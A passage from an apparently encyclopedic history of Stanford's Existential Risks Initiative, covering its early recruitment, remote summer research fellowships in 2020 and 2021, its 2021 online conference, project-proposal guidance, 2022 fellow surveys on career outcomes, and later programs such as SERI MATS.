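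Mukobi helped start an AI safety group that year and planned to "funnel" its most promising recruits onward. To protect the group's reputation, he also planned to avoid targeted outreach to "unaligned AI professors", which meant fewer chances to hear from the experts most likely to disagree. AI was advancing quickly at the same time, so his change of mind is not clear evidence that the group converted him.

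SERI was less exposed to this criticism than a student club because it had faculty directors, one of whom openly doubted that AI could take over. Wiblin suggested that student groups invite more outside experts who could answer serious objections, and SERI had planned a speaker series from the start. Jeyapragasan pointed out that people don't have to accept EA to work on existential risks, since *The Precipice* offers several reasons to do so. SERI's mission statement required only an interest in reducing the risks.

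## The first programs during the pandemic

SERI's first program was a summer research fellowship for Stanford undergraduates, which its student members designed as their first project together. According to The Stanford Daily, SERI had about 20 undergraduate members by 1 June 2020, some of them alumni of THINK 65 and others members of Stanford EA. The campus was closed, so they planned to run the fellowship remotely for ten weeks, from 22 June to 28 August, and to meet by video call. One of the students, Amy Dunphy, said SERI was trying to build a community of people who approached existential risks from different angles and were also friends.

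### The summer of 2020

Applicants needed a project and a mentor. The Stanford Daily reported in May that students had to find a mentor to apply, but in June it reported that SERI matched applicants with mentors who had experience of the risk the applicant wanted to study. Both could be true if SERI helped some students who had no mentor. Scores of applications had arrived within five days of the official launch, so SERI had probably started recruiting before the launch.

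The fellowship went ahead, but it is unclear how many of the planned 10 to 20 projects SERI funded. SERI's website has an archive of that summer's featured projects, listed in the menu of the *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference*.

Two early projects were a study of the "nuclear hotline" and a forecast of "AI takeoff" speeds, according to Founders Pledge. A hotline lets the leaders of nuclear powers talk directly in a crisis, before a misunderstanding leads to war. AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff would give people more time to notice and correct problems. Founders Pledge doesn't date the projects, but it called them past projects shortly after the April 2021 conference, so they probably come from the first summer.

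*Visualizing the Existential Risk Landscape* (Lorch, 2020) may describe another, though its connection to SERI is uncertain. Lorch thought that even people committed to preventing a catastrophe struggle to grasp how bad it would be. One reason is scope neglect, the tendency to feel much the same about a thousand deaths as about a million. Lorch studied such biases and explored whether data visualization could counteract them. Luby and Edwards had assigned fiction in their course for a similar reason.

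### Speakers and reading groups

In May 2020 SERI also planned a speaker series, online or in person. By July 2022, the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on SERI listed "various speaker events" among SERI's activities, so some talks evidently took place, but it is unclear whether they were part of this series or the summer fellowship.

Stanford EA held talks online, and kuhanj reported that speakers had called in from the UK, Australia and Sweden during the pandemic. There was also a speaker series on US policy, but it isn't clear which organization ran it. *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* lists the series among the things that members of Stanford EA's board had done, but the same list includes SERI's conference.

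The reading groups are better documented. Besides the groups on *The Precipice*, AI safety and biosecurity, Founders Pledge lists one on existential risks and the social sciences. Members of Stanford EA's board wrote its syllabus, and SERI later recommended a syllabus on the subject to students applying for the summer program.

The group on *The Precipice* met over Zoom in spring 2020, with discussion sheets in a shared document. More than half the participants came from outside Stanford. Attendance fell over the weeks, and Jeyapragasan thought the group would have become too small if only Stanford students could join.

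### Opening the programs to outsiders

Going online made it possible for SERI to admit people from anywhere, but its first fellowship, though remote, was still only for Stanford students.

Stanford EA moved faster, opening its introductory fellowship to the public in spring 2020. This took little extra work because several committed members were willing to spend an extra hour or two leading discussions. Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that people joined from Brazil, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, and that some lived in places with no EA group. Groups at several other universities, including UCLA and Caltech, later ran fellowships jointly with Stanford's.

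These courses helped lead to EA Virtual Programs, which offers introductory courses to people around the world. *There will now be EA Virtual Programs every month* (Chua and Abele, 2021) reported 959 participants in the first half of 2021 and another 289 in a summer round run with Stanford EA. In two earlier rounds, participants rated their likelihood of recommending the program at 9.15 out of 10 on average. However, only about 30 percent usually answered the surveys, and satisfied participants may have been more likely to reply.

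The people in these introductory courses should not be counted as SERI participants, because the courses taught effective altruism in general, while SERI's programs were about catastrophic risks. SERI opened its own program to people worldwide for the summer of 2021, and announced this on the Effective Altruism Forum the day before its April conference began.

### The April 2021 conference

Jeyapragasan regularly brainstormed new projects for the students, which led to the idea for a conference. The organizers invited applications on 26 March 2021 and held the conference online on 17 and 18 April. A week beforehand, they asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum to suggest questions for the speakers.

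More than 1,000 people from over 50 countries attended the online conference, according to *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI*. That was about ten times the enrollment of THINK 65. The figure comes from the organizers and may include people who watched only a few minutes of the two days of talks. The organization was less than a year old, and Jeyapragasan wrote that he and the student organizers had run the event almost entirely by themselves.

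SERI extended the summer program's application deadline to 21 April, which gave anyone who became interested during the conference weekend three days to apply.

### The summer of 2021

The second summer program was much larger than the first. In *Summer Research Internship* (2021), Jeyapragasan announced that it would again be virtual and last ten weeks, but that people anywhere could now apply. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research center at Oxford that worked on existential risks, was not offering its own summer fellowship that year, and its researchers and staff offered to help run SERI's program instead. One of the mentors welcomed this in a comment, but advised readers to apply elsewhere too, because it usually takes many applications to get one place.

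SERI's program had about 70 participants. Jeyapragasan claimed that SERI was running a large majority of the world's internships on existential risk and the long-term future that year, though he acknowledged that this was partly because FHI couldn't run its own.

SERI explained what it wanted from applicants in *Suggestions for Generating a Project Proposal for SERI's Summer Research Program*. The guide is undated but was probably for the 2021 program, because it refers to project ideas from 2020. Proposals had to be under 500 words and include a research question, a method, an argument that the project would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and the applicant's main doubts. The table gives some of SERI's examples.

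| What SERI wanted | Good example | Poor example |
|---|---|---|
| A focus on worst cases | What climate models imply about the worst outcomes of solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) | How climate change is affecting health in California |
| A project feasible in ten weeks | Simple models of how countries bargain in a crisis | Which government policies would best reduce the risk of pandemics |
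| Knowledge of earlier research | Exercises that give forecasters rapid feedback, which existing tools don't provide | Which institutions would better represent future generations, a question several papers had already answered |
| A clear path to impact | Specifications for DNA screening, to reduce the risk that someone releases a synthetic pandemic agent | How the social cost of carbon could justify the cost of faster emissions cuts |

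These rules would have excluded many ordinary climate projects, even though climate change had been the most common subject among the 2020 applications. Students could still propose projects on climate change, but they had to connect it to a threat to civilization. The guide was broader than SERI's mission statement in one respect, because it allowed projects to prevent any lasting loss of humanity's potential. That would include Bostrom's case of progress that permanently levels off.

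The suggested reading mixed academic work with informal posts on the Effective Altruism Forum and the AI Alignment Forum. Edwards later criticized this kind of online writing for bypassing expert review. But SERI also referred applicants to Google Scholar and university research centers, and told them to check what scholars had already done.

SERI's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* lists nine projects. Three concern AI, or four if one counts a project on treaties to reduce the danger from technology races. Two are about biological risks, and the others cover nuclear weapons, food and ecosystems. The spread is fairly even, although SERI chose which projects to feature.

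The food project was about nutrition after an abrupt loss of sunlight, which a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption could cause. Crops would fail around the world, so survivors would need "resilient foods" that they could still produce. The aim was to find combinations of these foods that would make a balanced diet.

One of the AI projects was on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from their behavior. This is useful when people find it hard to state their goals precisely. The project dealt with cases where the inference is harder because people make mistakes or several agents are responding to one another. The nuclear project examined nationalism, media and public opinion in India. Henry Bradley had chosen a related subject in THINK 65 a year earlier, nuclear war between India and Pakistan.

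Some of the research also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where writers published ten research posts with SERI's tag between August and November 2021. The posts seem to come from six projects, and their timing suggests that most were products of the summer program. Five of the posts belong to a series on transformative AI and computing power. Others are about how economists could help prevent pandemics and how nuclear espionage relates to governing AI. Ben Stewart concluded that disguised genetic sequences are probably not a biological threat yet.

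### Did the fellowship change careers?

The most detailed evidence about outcomes comes from joint surveys that SERI and similar initiatives in Cambridge and Switzerland gave their summer fellows in 2022, at the beginning, middle and end of the programs. Of the 78 fellows, 33 were at SERI. Across all the programs, 68 fellows answered at least one survey and 50 answered the last, but only 20 completed all three.

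At the start of the 2022 fellowship, fellows gave an average probability of about 80 percent that they would spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average did not measurably increase by the end, though there wasn't much room for it to. The result still weakens one argument for funding the fellowship, because Founders Pledge hoped that SERI would persuade students to spend part of their careers on these risks, and most of the fellows already intended to.

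The selection process may explain this, because SERI had about 325 applicants for 33 places and could choose people with a strong interest in the subject. At a similar program at the University of Chicago, about two-thirds of the fellows were new to effective altruism or existential risk, and the organizer reported that these newcomers came to think the work was dramatically more important. The Swiss program had deliberately admitted some applicants who knew less about the subject, and its fellows changed their career estimates more, although several became much less likely to pursue such work. If SERI wanted to influence careers, it might have done better to accept more undecided applicants.

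Fellows rated their gain in research skills at 5.7 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant the gain they would expect from an academic internship of similar length. But they ended the summer no more comfortable taking on a major research project. Many had been confident from the start, and a few became much less confident. When asked what had been most valuable, they most often chose networking, learning to do research and becoming stronger candidates for academic jobs.

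The 2020 and 2021 programs were entirely remote, so their fellows probably missed out on many contacts. In 2022, fully remote fellows felt comfortable asking about four other fellows for a career favor, compared with about ten for those who spent at least some time together. They also expected to stay in touch with two fellows instead of five. *Launching the SERI Summer Research Fellowship* (2022) had advertised an in-person program in Berkeley that year, but 21 of the program's 33 fellows worked remotely. The size of the effect is uncertain because the remote and in-person fellows were often in different programs and may have differed in other ways.

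SERI had also stopped asking applicants for a project proposal, a requirement that had given earlier students more control over what they studied. In the survey, nearly all SERI fellows credited themselves with less than half of their project idea, while most Cambridge fellows credited themselves with more than half.

Across the three programs, fellows most often ranked AI as the greatest existential risk, and climate change fell in the rankings over the summer. These rankings contrast sharply with SERI's first applications. The difference may be due more to who applied than to any change in views, because the first applications came only from Stanford undergraduates, while the 2022 fellows came from a much wider pool.

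The surveys had other weaknesses. They relied on fellows' own judgments and included no rejected applicants for comparison. The person who wrote up the results had helped design the Cambridge program's application process. Nobody followed up years later to see which jobs the fellows had taken.

### After the first programs

SERI's approach spread to other organizations, while its own fellowship eventually returned to serving Stanford students. By July 2022, the Cambridge initiative had received nearly $750,000 from Open Philanthropy for its fellowship, according to the EA Forum. In April 2022, Kidd, Warlop and ozhang (2022) announced the second round of SERI MATS, which paired established mentors with aspiring researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. SERI MATS later became a major independent program. By 2025, SERI's summer fellowship was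 open only to Stanford students, according to the initiative's *SERI Summer Fellowship*. The 2026 fellowship required students to work on campus and paid $8,000, according to CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship*. SERI also continued to hold public events. CISAC's program for the 2026 symposium, on emerging technologies and existential risk, includes sessions on AI, nuclear weapons, energy and biodefense, and time for research posters and student clubs.
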